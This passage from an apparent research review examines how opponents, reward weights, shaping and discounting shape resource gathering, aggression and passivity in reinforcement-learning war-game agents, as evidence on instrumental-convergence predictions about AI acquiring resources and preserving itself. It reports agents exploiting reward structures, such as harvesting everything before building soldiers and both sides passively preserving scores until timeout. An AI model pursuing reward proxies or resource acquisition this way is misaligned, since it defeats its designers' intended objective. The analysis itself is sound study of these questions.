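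These numbers measure how valuable positions are under calculated optimal policies, not whether trained agents chose to trap anyone. Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. The order of learning also favours A, which optimises against an opponent that can no longer change. In the apple games both sides kept learning, so a victim could learn to dodge or fire back.

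## Scripted opponents and self-play

An agent can learn to fight off only the attacks it encounters. In the apple games, the attacker was another learning agent, while the StarCraft II agents of 2017 faced a scripted opponent. Agents with the same reward can learn different behavior from these two kinds of opponent.

### Opponents that never change

An agent rewarded for the minerals it holds builds fewer soldiers as training goes on if the scripted opponent is too weak to reach its base, because it learns that no attack will come. The easiest StarCraft II script had a narrower weakness, which the most successful agent trained on the win/loss reward exploited with its flying buildings.

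A script can also be too strong. Suppose a worker costs 50 minerals and brings in one per step, but the script overruns the base at step 60 and the agent isn't yet skilled enough to prevent it. A worker bought at step 20 brings in 40 minerals before the end, 10 fewer than it cost. The agent learns not to buy workers, although the same worker would have brought in 480 minerals in a match of 500 steps. A win/loss reward works even worse here, because every match ends at −1, the network soon predicts −1, and no action has an advantage over any other. Turner's reward for final resources has the same problem if defeat leaves the agent with nothing.

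A script that is neither too weak nor too strong can teach an agent to defend, but perhaps only against that script. If the attack always comes from the left at minute four, an agent that keeps its soldiers there at that time is as safe as one that scouts and can repel an attack from anywhere. Training therefore favours the first agent, because scouting uses resources without making the second any safer.

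### Training against scripts in microRTS

microRTS is a small war game built for research. Workers fetch resources across a grid, and a base and barracks turn the resources into more workers and soldiers. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, used PPO to train agents on one 16-by-16 map, with reward weights that they picked by hand.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Win, draw or loss | +10, 0 or −10 |
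| Harvesting one resource | +1 |
| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |
| Producing a combat unit | +4 |
| Ordering a valid attack | +1 |

The reward gives points for harvesting, producing soldiers and attacking, and three soldiers earn more points than a victory. An agent that fights under this reward therefore hasn't necessarily learned that fighting protects its income.

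Huang and colleagues first trained agents against CoacAI alone, the script that won the 2020 microRTS competition. These agents often lost to scripts as simple as WorkerRush, which had finished eighth. The researchers then trained agents against a mixture of scripts. Of the 24 matches run in parallel, 18 were against CoacAI, and two each were against WorkerRush, LightRush (another rushing script), and a script that acts at random but tends to attack when it can. The mixture helped a good deal when the network gave orders to all its units at once, and less when it gave orders to one unit at a time.

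The best agent trained on the mixture played 100 matches against each of 13 bots and won 91 per cent overall. It had trained against four of the 13, so the figure partly measures how well it had learned to beat familiar scripts.

The agent's hardest opponent was Droplet, which usually attacks early with its workers and plans by searching ahead. Droplet tended to win by destroying the agent's first barracks, which rarely happened in matches with other bots. The agent would then keep trying to build another until it ran out of resources. When the first barracks survived, the agent usually won. It evidently had the skills to beat Droplet but had seldom practised what to do after losing its barracks.

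Huang and colleagues' results depended more on hiding illegal orders from the agent than on its opponents. Hiding these orders kept the agent from wasting its exploration on them. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) reports that their agents won 82 per cent of matches when illegal orders were hidden and none when they weren't.

How well agents gathered also did not reliably predict how often they won. Training runs that differed only in their random starting point usually earned about the same total reward, but their win-loss records could differ drastically. Agents that gave all their orders at once harvested more effectively, built more barracks and soldiers, and earned much more reward than those that gave orders one unit at a time, but the two groups won about equally often. Some of the agents that gave all their orders at once harvested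 with three workers, which Huang and colleagues had not seen any existing bot do.

### A truce between two learners

In self-play, a beginner meets a beginner and an expert meets an expert, so the opponent is never hopelessly weak or strong for long. But the rival's behaviour now depends on the reward as well. Suppose that each of two players decides at the start of a match whether to keep the peace or attack, and that they finish with these resources, the agent's first and the rival's second:

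| | Rival keeps the peace | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps the peace | 100, 100 | 20, 80 |
| Agent attacks | 80, 20 | 50, 50 |

If each player's reward is its own resources, its best choice depends on what the other player does. A player earns 100 by staying peaceful and 80 by attacking if its rival is peaceful, but 20 by staying peaceful and 50 by attacking if its rival attacks. Mutual peace and mutual war are therefore both equilibria, outcomes in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone. Both players earn less in war than in peace, but the first to stop attacking drops from 50 to 20.

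Where training ends up depends on where it starts. If the rival keeps the peace with probability *p*, the expected rewards are

$$\text{peace}=20+80p,\qquad \text{attack}=50+30p$$

and peace is better only when *p* is above 0.6. Two agents that begin by choosing at random, with *p* at 0.5, get 60 from peace and 65 from attacking, so both drift towards war. In StarCraft II an untrained agent hardly ever manages an attack, so *p* starts close to 1 and peace earns more. A truce there could last for thousands of matches simply because neither side has stumbled on a working army.

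Small changes to the reward or the spoils end the truce. Each pair of numbers in the next table shows the agent's reward first for keeping the peace, then for attacking.

| Version | Against a peaceful rival | Against an attacker | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own resources | 100 or 80 | 20 or 50 | peace or war |
| Own resources minus the rival's | 0 or 60 | −60 or 0 | war |
| Own resources, with 130 for a lone attacker | 100 or 130 | 20 or 50 | war |

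When the reward is the difference in resources, attacking dominates: it earns more whatever the rival does. Two players who both grow rich in peace each score 0. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's team of Dota 2 agents, trained on its own reward minus the enemy team's. Subtracting only part of the rival's resources can be enough to favor attacking. If the reward is the agent's own stock minus a fraction β of the rival's, peace with a peaceful rival earns 100 − 100β and attacking earns 80 − 20β, so attacking is better once β exceeds a quarter. A win/loss reward has a similar effect if peace leads to a draw and a lone attack leads to victory.

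The third version keeps the same reward but changes the game so that a lone attacker finishes with 130. Attacking now earns more whether or not the other player attacks, so both attack and finish with 50 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Leibo and colleagues found between their apple gatherers. A player has a motive to break the truce once a lone attacker's total exceeds the 100 that peace would bring. Retaliation could restore the truce if the victim can strike back hard enough to reduce the attacker's total to less than 100.

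A scripted opponent follows a fixed strategy, so the agent trains against only one column of the table. An agent rewarded for its own resources learns to stay peaceful against a peaceful script and to fight against an aggressive one. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could easily mistake the effect of the script for the effect of the reward.

### Aggression in CodeCraft

In *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clemens Winter (2021) trained agents entirely by self-play in CodeCraft, a game he designed. Each player starts with one large drone, the mothership. Depending on their equipment, drones can harvest mineral crystals, build other drones and fire missiles. A player wins by destroying every enemy drone.

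Winter gave each side a score *S*, the total cost of its surviving drones with an adjustment for damage. At every step the agent's reward was the change in

$$\frac{2S_{\text{self}}}{S_{\text{self}}+S_{\text{opponent}}}-1$$

and it received 2 more points for eliminating the opponent. The expression is 0 when the sides are equal and 1 when the opponent has nothing left. Suppose both sides have drones worth 100. If the agent builds another 50, the expression rises to 0.2, and if it destroys 50 of the enemy's, to 0.33. If both sides double their fleets, it stays at 0. With the numbers from the truce, a lone attack would earn 0.6 and peace nothing, so attacking would dominate here too.

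The agents became aggressive. One agent that Winter followed through training shifted to building armed drones within the first million steps. By ten million, it grouped its drones, retreated when outnumbered, and waited for a larger army before attacking a mothership. Fully trained agents almost always attacked early and hardly ever invested in their economies. They still gathered resources, and usually delayed their first new drone until they had found a crystal and harvested enough to build a fast, well-armed one. But they harvested to build the next armed drone and seldom built drones to harvest more.

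Winter suggests that training may have failed to discover slower, richer strategies, or that such strategies may not work in CodeCraft. Results from microRTS give some support to the first explanation, at least for long matches. Goodfriend found early rushes strong on every known competition map except the largest, which seemed to favour building up forces before attacking. His agents struggled to learn this build-up. On that map, his main agent won 98 per cent of its matches against a simple rushing script and none against three better ones. Another of his agents averaged about 3,500 steps per match there, compared with 925 on the next largest map, so early investment had far more time to produce an advantage.

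The reward wasn't enough to make Winter's agents attack, either. When he trained them on the unmodified game, they often got stuck in overly defensive tactics. He therefore varied the rules during training, making neglected types of drone cheaper and starting on tiny maps where even random movement brought the two sides into contact. Attacking was already in the agents' interest, but without these changes too few would have learned to do it well. In a separate test, Winter removed the continuous reward and left only the 2 points for winning. The agents still learned to play, though less well.

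### Stages of self-play in Lux

*Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives a much fuller account of gathering. It uses Lux, a game in which two teams of workers collect wood, coal and uranium and build city tiles. The team with more city tiles after 360 turns wins. Workers have no weapons, but they can occupy ground and block the enemy. A team can also lose everything without being attacked if its cities run out of fuel at night. An isolated tile burns 23 units of fuel per turn, or 230 over a ten-turn night, while a worker's full load of wood supplies 100. Each adjacent friendly tile saves 5 units per turn.

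One neural network controlled all of a team's workers and cities and was trained with PPO in self-play. At first the agents learned to collect resources, build city tiles and deliver fuel, but they built more tiles than they could keep fueled, so large cities ran out and vanished during the night.

After about five million matches, groups of workers began to coordinate. They built city tiles near resources to shorten trips, in blocks to save fuel, and in long rows to keep the enemy out. Workers also lined up diagonally and advanced or retreated together, and when one died, another nearby took its place. Chen and colleagues found that diagonal lines of at least five workers generally became more frequent during training. So did the proportion of city tiles that survived (the final number divided by the largest number during the match).

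The agents then learned to coordinate across the whole map. Wood in Lux regrows unless workers clear a square completely, and the agents learned to leave trees standing and build city tiles around them. In some matches they collected more than five times the wood originally on the map. In one match their stock of fuel grew until turn 240, and then they spent it on city tiles. Shortly before the end they also cut down the trees they had protected.

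Perolat and colleagues' apple gatherers, by contrast, stripped their map of apples until they learned to drive one another away. The difference is probably partly because a single network controls each Lux team. No worker has its own reward, so none gains by taking the last tree before a teammate does. The enemy might still take it, which gives the team a reason to surround the woods.

These results also depended on the rewards used during self-play. Chen and colleagues first rewarded agents for fuel, workers, city tiles and research, then for the final margin in city tiles, and finally only for winning or losing. Agents that went through all three phases won more than 90 per cent of their matches against the program that had won a public Lux contest. Agents trained on the win/loss reward from the start hardly learned the basic skills and won almost none. When two unskilled teams play each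 other, one usually wins, but largely by luck, so neither learns much from the result.

The researchers compared different sequences of rewards but never trained the same agent against a script, so their results can't separate the effect of the opponent from the effect of the rewards.

### Blind spots, cycles and AlphaStar's league

An agent trained only against itself may never face an opponent with different habits. Winter's agents tended to send their drones to the place where they had last seen an enemy and keep them there. This worked in self-play because the other side did the same, so the two forces soon met. A script called Destroyer sends out fast scouts that take few resources to build, and some agents chased a scout's last position with their whole army while Destroyer killed their undefended mothership. They won about 70 per cent of their matches against Destroyer and 90 to 98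 per cent against Replicator, a script that invests in its economy first.

Goodfriend's agent, which in 2023 became the first trained by deep reinforcement learning to win the microRTS competition, initially had a larger weakness. After training against itself and earlier versions of itself, it won 91 per cent of its matches against the bots that Huang and colleagues had used, but only 20 per cent against CoacAI. Goodfriend then continued training with half the matches against CoacAI, and later against CoacAI and Mayari, the 2021 competition winner. The agent's overall win rate rose to 98 per cent, and it won about 90 per cent of its matches against each of these two bots.

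This suggests that training against scripts can fix weaknesses that self-play leaves, but Goodfriend also improved the rules for hiding useless orders, altered the network slightly and put more weight on the win/loss reward. He notes that Huang and colleagues' agents that gave all their orders at once usually lost to CoacAI, even though most of their training matches were against it. The method of control may therefore explain part of the weakness. Huang and colleagues' paper left self-play for future work, but Goodfriend reports that they had tried it without improving the win rate. He suspects a bug that made the program treat unowned resources as the opponent's when the agent was the second player.

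Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose an early rush beats a player who spends everything on workers, a heavy defence beats the rush, and the player with all the workers eventually overwhelms the defender. An agent that trains only against its latest copy may learn to rush, then to defend, then to build workers, at which point rushing works again. Each version beats the one before, so its win rate suggests steady progress. How much the agent gathers then depends partly on where in the cycle training stops.

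Keeping earlier versions as opponents makes the cycle less likely to continue, because a defender that still meets worker-builders can't forget how to beat them. The training program can also favour the opponents that beat the agent most often. If it chooses opponents in proportion to the agent's loss rate against them, an old version that beats the agent in 60 per cent of their matches is chosen six times as often as one that beats it in 10 per cent.

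DeepMind's AlphaStar used a version of this rule in a training setup called a league. DeepMind first trained networks to imitate human players, which Goodfriend says put the networks in the top 16 per cent of players before any reinforcement learning. It then trained several agents in parallel and gave them different opponents to beat. Some agents, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, which in turn trained against them. An exploiter can specialise in one peculiar attack and needn't play well against anyone else. Plain self-play has no such specialist, because the agent's only opponent is a copy that shares its habits and explores much the same strategies. Training the league took 44 days on thousands of processors.

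A league could also end a truce without changing how the peaceful agents are rewarded. In the example where a lone attacker earns 80, peace earns more only if at least 60 per cent of rivals are peaceful. If the league adds enough exploiters rewarded for winning that an agent faces attackers in more than 40 per cent of its matches, that agent earns more by attacking too, even if it is rewarded only for its own resources.

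Scripts are also a poor test of an agent's skill. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), on the online war game Generals.io, describes an earlier self-play agent that won 77 per cent of its matches against a script called Flobot. Human.exe, a hobbyist's program that uses no machine learning, beats both that agent and Flobot in most matches and has consistently ranked among the game's top players. The agent's 77 per cent win rate therefore shows mainly that Flobot was a weak opponent.

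### Gathering measured, or only winning

These experiments were mostly attempts to build strong players, and their authors recorded gathering only when it helped to explain the play.

| Study | Opponents in training | What it reports about gathering | What it reports about winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | scripts | observations of harvesting, without figures | 91 per cent against 13 bots |
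| Goodfriend | itself, then scripts as well | nothing in the main results | 98 per cent against a similar group |
| Winter | itself | types of drone built | 90 to 98 per cent against one script, about 70 against another |
| Chen and colleagues | itself | wood collected, fuel stored, cities surviving | over 90 per cent against a contest winner |

None of these agents was rewarded only for resources throughout training, since every study also rewarded winning at some stage, and those in microRTS and CodeCraft rewarded military strength as well. Huang and colleagues' switch from CoacAI to a mixture of scripts best isolates the effect of opponents because the reward stayed the same, but the comparison covers wins and losses, not income.

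Chen and colleagues measured wood and surviving cities in matches where the same policy played both sides. Sparing a tree is most useful when the other team also leaves it standing or can't reach it. Against a rival that cuts down every tree within reach, an agent that spares trees could end up with less wood than if it had cut them down first.

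## Reward weights, schedules and training settings

Opponents determine which attacks an agent faces in training. The designer also chooses how much reward each event earns, whether those amounts change during training, and how heavily to discount future rewards. Even with the same game and opponent, these choices can determine whether an agent gathers every resource on the map before it builds any soldiers.

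### A distant win and a harvest now

The microRTS reward that Huang and colleagues picked by hand gave 10 points for a win and 1 for each resource harvested, but discounting can make an immediate harvest worth more than a distant win. At γ = 0.99, a win 500 steps away is worth 10 × 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.07, while a harvest now is worth 1. The win is worth more than that one harvest only when it is less than about 230 steps away. For the two to be equal at 500 steps, the reward for winning would have to be about 150.

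Raising the discount factor to γ = 0.999 makes the same win worth about 6, but it also raises the value of all the harvests the agent could make before winning, which limits the benefit. With no discounting, an agent that can win whenever it likes loses nothing by waiting, so its best policy is to harvest everything first and then win.

An agent with a low discount factor has almost no incentive to win for most of a long match, even though its reward includes winning. Experiments with mixed rewards are therefore relevant to Turner's prediction, although they don't isolate a resource reward.

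### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how a designer can reward progress without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, starts with a potential Φ(*s*), a number for every state of the game. It might be the amount of resources the agent holds. When the game moves from state *s* to state *s*′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

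$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a match of *T* steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\cdots=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the designer sets Φ to zero in every final state, only −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so this term shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

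A plain harvest bonus doesn't cancel out. Suppose an agent starts with nothing and can win either at step 100 after 5 harvests or at step 400 after 40. The harvests are evenly spaced, γ is 0.999 and a win earns 10 points. The table gives the discounted returns to the nearest whole number.

| Reward | Quick win | Slow win |
|---|---|---|
| Win only | 9 | 7 |
| Win plus 1 per harvest | 14 | 40 |
| Win plus potential-based shaping | 9 | 7 |

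Φ must be zero in the final state. If it still equalled the agent's stock there, the term γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>T</sub>) would remain, and the agent would receive a reward for final resources much like Turner's. Without discounting, the Blizzard score reward is of this kind.

Potential-based shaping is useful because it rewards the agent when it harvests, instead of hundreds of steps later when it wins. This changes which actions training strengthens first, so a run that stops short of the best policy may produce a different policy than it would without shaping.

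The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn. Wang and Soatto's *MiniHedgemony* summarises a 2011 result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that this type of shaping preserves a game's equilibria but can change which one the agents reach, leaving them better or worse off. In the truce example, both peace and war would remain equilibria. But if the potential rises with the size of an agent's army, both players may build soldiers earlier and attack more often by accident, until keeping the peace no longer benefits them.

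### Harvesting first, soldiers later

*Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) studied agents that pursue intermediate rewards too much. In one of its microRTS tasks, the agent had to produce as many combat units as possible, and the true objective gave 1 point per unit. The shaped reward, which was not potential-based, gave 7 points per combat unit and 1 each for harvesting a resource, returning it to base and constructing a building.

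Agents trained on the true objective alone produced almost nothing, because they hardly ever built a soldier by chance. Agents trained on the shaped reward averaged 9.57 units, but they typically started building them only after harvesting every resource. Huang and Ontañón think the agents learned to harvest first because the harvesting rewards were the easiest to find. This order may have been a poor strategy even under the shaped reward, since a soldier earned seven times as much as a harvest and discounting favours earning that reward early. It would also have left the agents undefended if an enemy had attacked during the harvest.

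The proposed remedy, action guidance, trains two policies on the same matches. An auxiliary agent learns from the shaped reward, and a main agent learns only from the true objective. At first the auxiliary agent chooses 95 per cent of the actions, so the main agent sees soldiers being built and can learn from the points they earn. The auxiliary agent's share then falls, usually to zero.

The length of this handover changed how the main agent gathered, although its own reward was the same either way. After a short handover, it learned to harvest and produce soldiers at the same time. After a long one, it harvested everything first, like the agents trained on the shaped reward. In two matches that Huang and Ontañón use to illustrate the difference, an agent trained with guidance had three combat units by step 890, and an agent trained on the shaped reward had three by step 1,410.

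Agents also played the full game against an opponent that acted at random but favoured attacking and harvesting. A win counted 1 and a loss −1. Over ten runs, agents trained only on the result averaged −0.07, agents trained on a shaped reward 0.08, and the best version of action guidance 0.52. The shaped reward gave 5 points for a win and 7 for each combat unit, so one combat unit earned more than a win. Some of the agents trained on it rushed the enemy with workers, while others concentrated on harvesting and production. In one match, such an agent had workers, a barracks and soldiers but still hadn't won by step 6,000. An agent trained with action guidance was about to win by step 440.

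The slow agent gathered, survived and built an army, which is consistent with Turner's prediction, but its opponent was too weak to test its defence. The short handover worked well in the production task but failed in the full game, where the agents averaged about −0.05. A schedule that removes the bias towards harvesting may also remove the help too early.

### Phased rewards in microRTS

Goodfriend varied the reward weights during the initial training of his competition-winning agent, RAISocketAI. The network separately predicted a shaped reward close to that of Huang and colleagues, the match result, and the difference in cost between the two sides' units. Goodfriend used the weights to combine the three advantages.

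| Phase | Length in steps | Shaped reward | Win/loss | Difference in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 million | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Middle | 30 million | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Last | 60 million | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The reward weights changed gradually over 60 million steps between phases. By the last phase, the agent received no direct reward for harvesting, so harvesting was useful only if it helped the agent win.

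Each reward also had its own discount factor. It was 0.99 for the shaped reward and 0.999 for the other two, so a distant win still counted, while the shaped reward counted mainly in the near term.

The result didn't hold on every map. On one where the resources lay far from the bases, the agent won less than 10 per cent of its matches. Goodfriend then trained the same network further on that map alone, raising the weight of the shaped reward to 0.4 and later reducing it to zero again. After this, the agent won more than 90 per cent. He did the same for two other maps, one of which has a wall of resources between the players. He didn't test whether the agent could have adapted without the shaped reward during this further training, and he reported wins but not income.

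In later work he dropped the shaped reward. He first trained networks to imitate the script Mayari, then continued with reinforcement learning on the win/loss reward alone. These agents won 88 per cent of their benchmark matches, the same as RAISocketAI, so an agent that can already harvest evidently doesn't need a harvesting reward to play well.

On the largest map, however, reinforcement learning made the agent worse. The network trained by imitation beat Mayari in 40 per cent of matches and CoacAI in 20 per cent, but after reinforcement learning it won only 5 per cent and 0 per cent. Goodfriend had raised the discount factor for this map to 0.99983, so that a win 3,500 steps away kept about 55 per cent of its value, compared with 3 per cent at 0.999. Even when the reward for a win still has much of its value at the opening, the agent may not learn which opening moves led to the win.

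### A longer horizon in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and players collect gold by killing computer-controlled creatures. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) wanted OpenAI Five to win, but also rewarded it for events such as collecting resources and penalised it when its heroes died. They chose the rewards at the start from their knowledge of the game, made only minor changes later, and considered the extra rewards important for successful training. They also subtracted the enemy team's reward, so denying the enemy 300 gold was worth as much as collecting 300. This favours conflict, as in the truce example.

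The agents' approach to gathering changed a good deal over ten months of training. Early on, they preferred large group fights to saving up resources. They often won within 20 minutes if they got ahead, but if the enemy avoided them, they couldn't recover and lost after more than 45 minutes. Later they still fought in groups when they were well ahead, but avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind. Longer training is a plausible explanation, since the reward hardly changed, but the researchers also altered the game version, the network and the available actions along the way, which could also have contributed. They based their account of the playing style on human players' comments, and warn that style is hard to analyse rigorously.

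They tested one training setting more carefully. They defined the agent's horizon as

$$H=\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

where τ is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. A horizon of 180 seconds corresponds to γ of about 0.9993. At that setting, a reward six minutes away keeps about 14 per cent of its value, and with a 12-minute horizon it keeps 61 per cent. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with the 180-second horizon and continued its training with several others. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, though the gains shrank.

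A longer horizon would presumably favour investment and defence, since both use resources now and bring benefits later. Berner and colleagues measured only wins, so their experiment doesn't show whether the agents gathered more or died less. All their agents had also already learned to play well. An untrained agent with a 12-minute horizon might learn very slowly, because it would have to work out which of thousands of actions led to each reward.

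### Land and castles in Generals.io

Generals.io has a simpler economy, in which soldiers are both the currency and the army. Each player starts with one base, called the general, and spreads over a grid. Every square a player holds produces a soldier at regular intervals. Castles produce soldiers much faster, but capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 soldiers. A player wins by capturing the enemy's general.

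*Artificial Generals Intelligence* describes an agent that first imitated strong human players and then trained by self-play with potential-based shaping. The potential was

$$\Phi=0.3\,\phi_{\text{land}}+0.3\,\phi_{\text{army}}+0.4\,\phi_{\text{castle}}$$

where each φ is the logarithm of the agent's total divided by the enemy's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Growing at the same rate as the enemy leaves the potential unchanged.

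Without shaping, self-play produced an agent that spent most of its time massing soldiers and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. With shaping, the agent focused on building a material advantage and avoided needless risks. It won 71.9 per cent of 2,000 matches against the unshaped agent. The theorem for a single learner implies that this shaping cannot change the best policy, but the shaping did change the policy that training found in 36 hours or less on one graphics processor.

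A later experiment suggests that part of the difference comes from the length of training. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained four agents on the win/loss reward alone and four with shaping added. Both groups used the same four random seeds, which fix the network's starting values and the other random choices in a run. This time the potential counted only land and army, and was zero at the end of the match. Straka and colleagues compared the agents by Elo, a rating based on wins and losses.

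| Training iterations | Average lead of the shaped agents |
|---|---|
| up to about 1,500 | behind |
| 5,000 to 6,000 | 149 Elo |
| 10,000 | 93 Elo |

At 5,000 iterations the shaped agents won 75 per cent of direct matches, and at 10,000 they won 65 per cent. Chance had a large effect that the average does not show. By the end, two of the four pairs were level, while in the other two the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 Elo. Four pairs are too few to tell whether those leads would also have disappeared.

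Straka and colleagues trained their final agent without reward shaping, on roughly ten times as much play. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder, and won 189 matches to 67 against a player whom the community considers the best ever. Its training matches averaged about 730 turns, but the team did not discount rewards, so a win counted in full however late it came.

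It did need a curriculum, because an untrained agent almost never captures a general at least 17 steps away, and training at that distance from the start didn't work. The researchers began with the generals 2 to 6 squares apart and increased the distance in five stages. The agent therefore learned to attack before it had to handle long matches. This order could affect how much land an agent takes before it fights, but the researchers compared ratings and didn't report land or castles.

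### Rewards for caution in MiniHedgemony

Wang and Soatto, two Stanford students, asked most directly whether changing the reward changes an agent's strategy. Their game, MiniHedgemony, is a small version of Hedgemony, which the research organisation RAND developed to help defence planners divide limited resources between present readiness, modernisation and other needs. Each game lasts 20 turns. An attacker and a defender choose their actions at the same time, and each sees only part of the situation, summarised in 23 numbers.

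Wang and Soatto first trained each side for 150 million steps against a scripted opponent, because two untrained agents tended to reinforce each other's bad habits. The agents then trained in a league, where one side learned by playing against a pool of frozen earlier versions of the other. At fixed intervals they added a copy of the learner to its own side's pool, and from time to time the two sides swapped roles. They gave the networks memory because agents without it had been unstable.

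Under the game's own scoring rules, the agents improved steadily for about 50 generations. The attacker rose from below 300 Elo to nearly 1,600 and the defender from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000. In the later, stable part of training, the attacker gained about 140 Elo per 100 million steps and the defender only 77, with much more scatter. Wang and Soatto suggest that an attacker can perfect a few methods of applying pressure, while a defender has to prepare for many. To compensate, they gave the defender twice the attacker's training budget. If the same holds in other war games, agents may need more training to learn to survive than to learn to attack.

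They then changed the reward, keeping the game, starting conditions and training method as constant as they could. A loss-averse version penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and an action-cost version discouraged unnecessary or expensive actions. Neither produced the disciplined strategies they had hoped for. Many matches ran out of time, and in some runs both sides learned to preserve their scores without seriously competing.

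A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −λ and a timeout 0. An agent that forces a decisive fight and wins it with probability *p* can expect

$$p-\lambda(1-p)$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the agent needs better than even odds. With λ = 3 it needs a 75 per cent chance of winning, which two evenly matched sides can't both have, so neither should fight. An action cost *c* raises the threshold further, to (λ + *c*)/(1 + λ). Self-play makes the problem worse by keeping the opponents close in strength.

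Wang and Soatto's explanation is that the original game already rewards caution, so the new terms rewarded it a second time. Neither term was potential-based, and they expected both to change the equilibrium. Passive play also kept the agents from losing, but a reward that penalises losses rewards survival directly. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent would protect itself to preserve its income.

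The stability of training depended on another choice. Ordinary PPO improved the agents at first, then their ratings collapsed and only partly recovered. A second version added a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy π and a saved reference policy:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

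The divergence is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. If the reference chooses between two actions at 50–50, a shift to 60–40 gives a divergence of 0.02 and a shift to 90–10 gives 0.37. The penalty therefore discourages large changes much more than small ones. The agents' ratings stayed stable with the penalty, but Straka and colleagues found that training in Generals.io remained stable without a similar one, so it isn't always necessary.

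MiniHedgemony offers at best suggestive evidence about the prediction on resources. It is a course project, and the agents don't yet play at human level. Wang and Soatto planned to compare strategies only between rewards under which later generations reliably beat earlier ones, but the altered rewards never met that condition. The passivity may therefore be the best response to the reward, a failure of training, or both. Wang and Soatto also didn't train any agent on resources alone.

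### Settings whose effect on gathering is unknown

Leibo and colleagues' apple game remains the clearest test of training settings, because they varied the discount factor and network size and measured aggression directly. Most studies of strategy games report only how strongly the agents play. For instance, Straka and colleagues tried three combinations of schedules for the learning rate and the exploration bonus, with one run each, and found similar ratings, but equally strong agents could still gather very differently. None of these studies varied the exploration bonus or the learning rate alone and measured income or survival, so the effect of either setting on Turner's prediction is untested.

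Chance has a large effect on how strong agents become and at least some effect on what they build. Straka and colleagues trained five agents with identical settings except for the seed, and their final ratings ranged from 1,669 to 2,133. The highest-rated agent should beat the lowest-rated in more than 90 per cent of matches. In one version of Huang and Ontañón's production task, agents averaged 2.95 combat units with a standard deviation of 4.48, because some learned to build them and others built hardly any. Skipping updates from batches that contained no reward raised the average to 9.48 and made the results much more consistent across runs.

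Turner's *f*(*T* | α) is a probability over this kind of variation, and a handful of runs is too few to estimate it precisely. If ten agents trained with the same weights all survived, the chance of a run producing an agent that dies could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With four runs, as in the Generals.io comparison, it could be as high as 53 per cent.

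## Whether gathering is a means or an end for the trained agent

A StarCraft II agent that mines steadily in every match may do so because training rewarded it for minerals, or because it needs minerals to build the soldiers that win matches. It may also have learned to mine when mining was useful, and continue in situations where it no longer helps. Its mining is instrumental in Omohundro's and Bostrom's sense only if it mines because minerals help it get something else.

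### What each explanation predicts

Ordinary matches can't settle whether the agent gathers minerals as a means or an end, because minerals are useful in all of them and every explanation predicts the same play. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation, so watching more of these matches wouldn't change the odds.

An experimenter can make the predictions differ by training an agent in the ordinary game and then changing the game. The experimenter could make minerals useless by closing every production building, remove the enemy's army, or put the enemy's last building within reach of the agent's starting soldiers. The table gives the expected results. In the first three rows the policy is frozen, so the agent can't learn from the change.

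| Change to the game | Reward paid for mining | Mining is a means to winning | Mining is a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals buy nothing | keeps mining | stops mining | keeps mining |
| The rival can't attack | keeps mining | mines only enough for its own attack | mines as much as before |
| The agent can win without an economy | mines before it wins, if it wins at all | wins at once | mines before it wins |
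| Training continues after the change | keeps mining | mines no more than it needs | gradually stops |

Reward no longer affects a frozen policy, so a habit looks much the same as behaviour that earned reward in training. Further training can distinguish them if the habit lowers the agent's return. With a win/loss reward and γ = 0.999, needless mining that delays a win by 400 steps reduces the return by a third, so training discourages it. Without discounting, the delay doesn't reduce the return, and the habit could last indefinitely.

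Whether gathering is a means or an end is easier to study when the reward gives no points for the resource. The microRTS agents that harvested everything before building soldiers don't meet this condition, because their reward included points for harvesting.

An agent might also stop mining because the altered game is unfamiliar. A good control is an equally unfamiliar change that leaves minerals useful, such as giving the crystals a new colour. If the agent mines normally with that change and stops only when minerals are useless, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation.

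### Keys that open nothing

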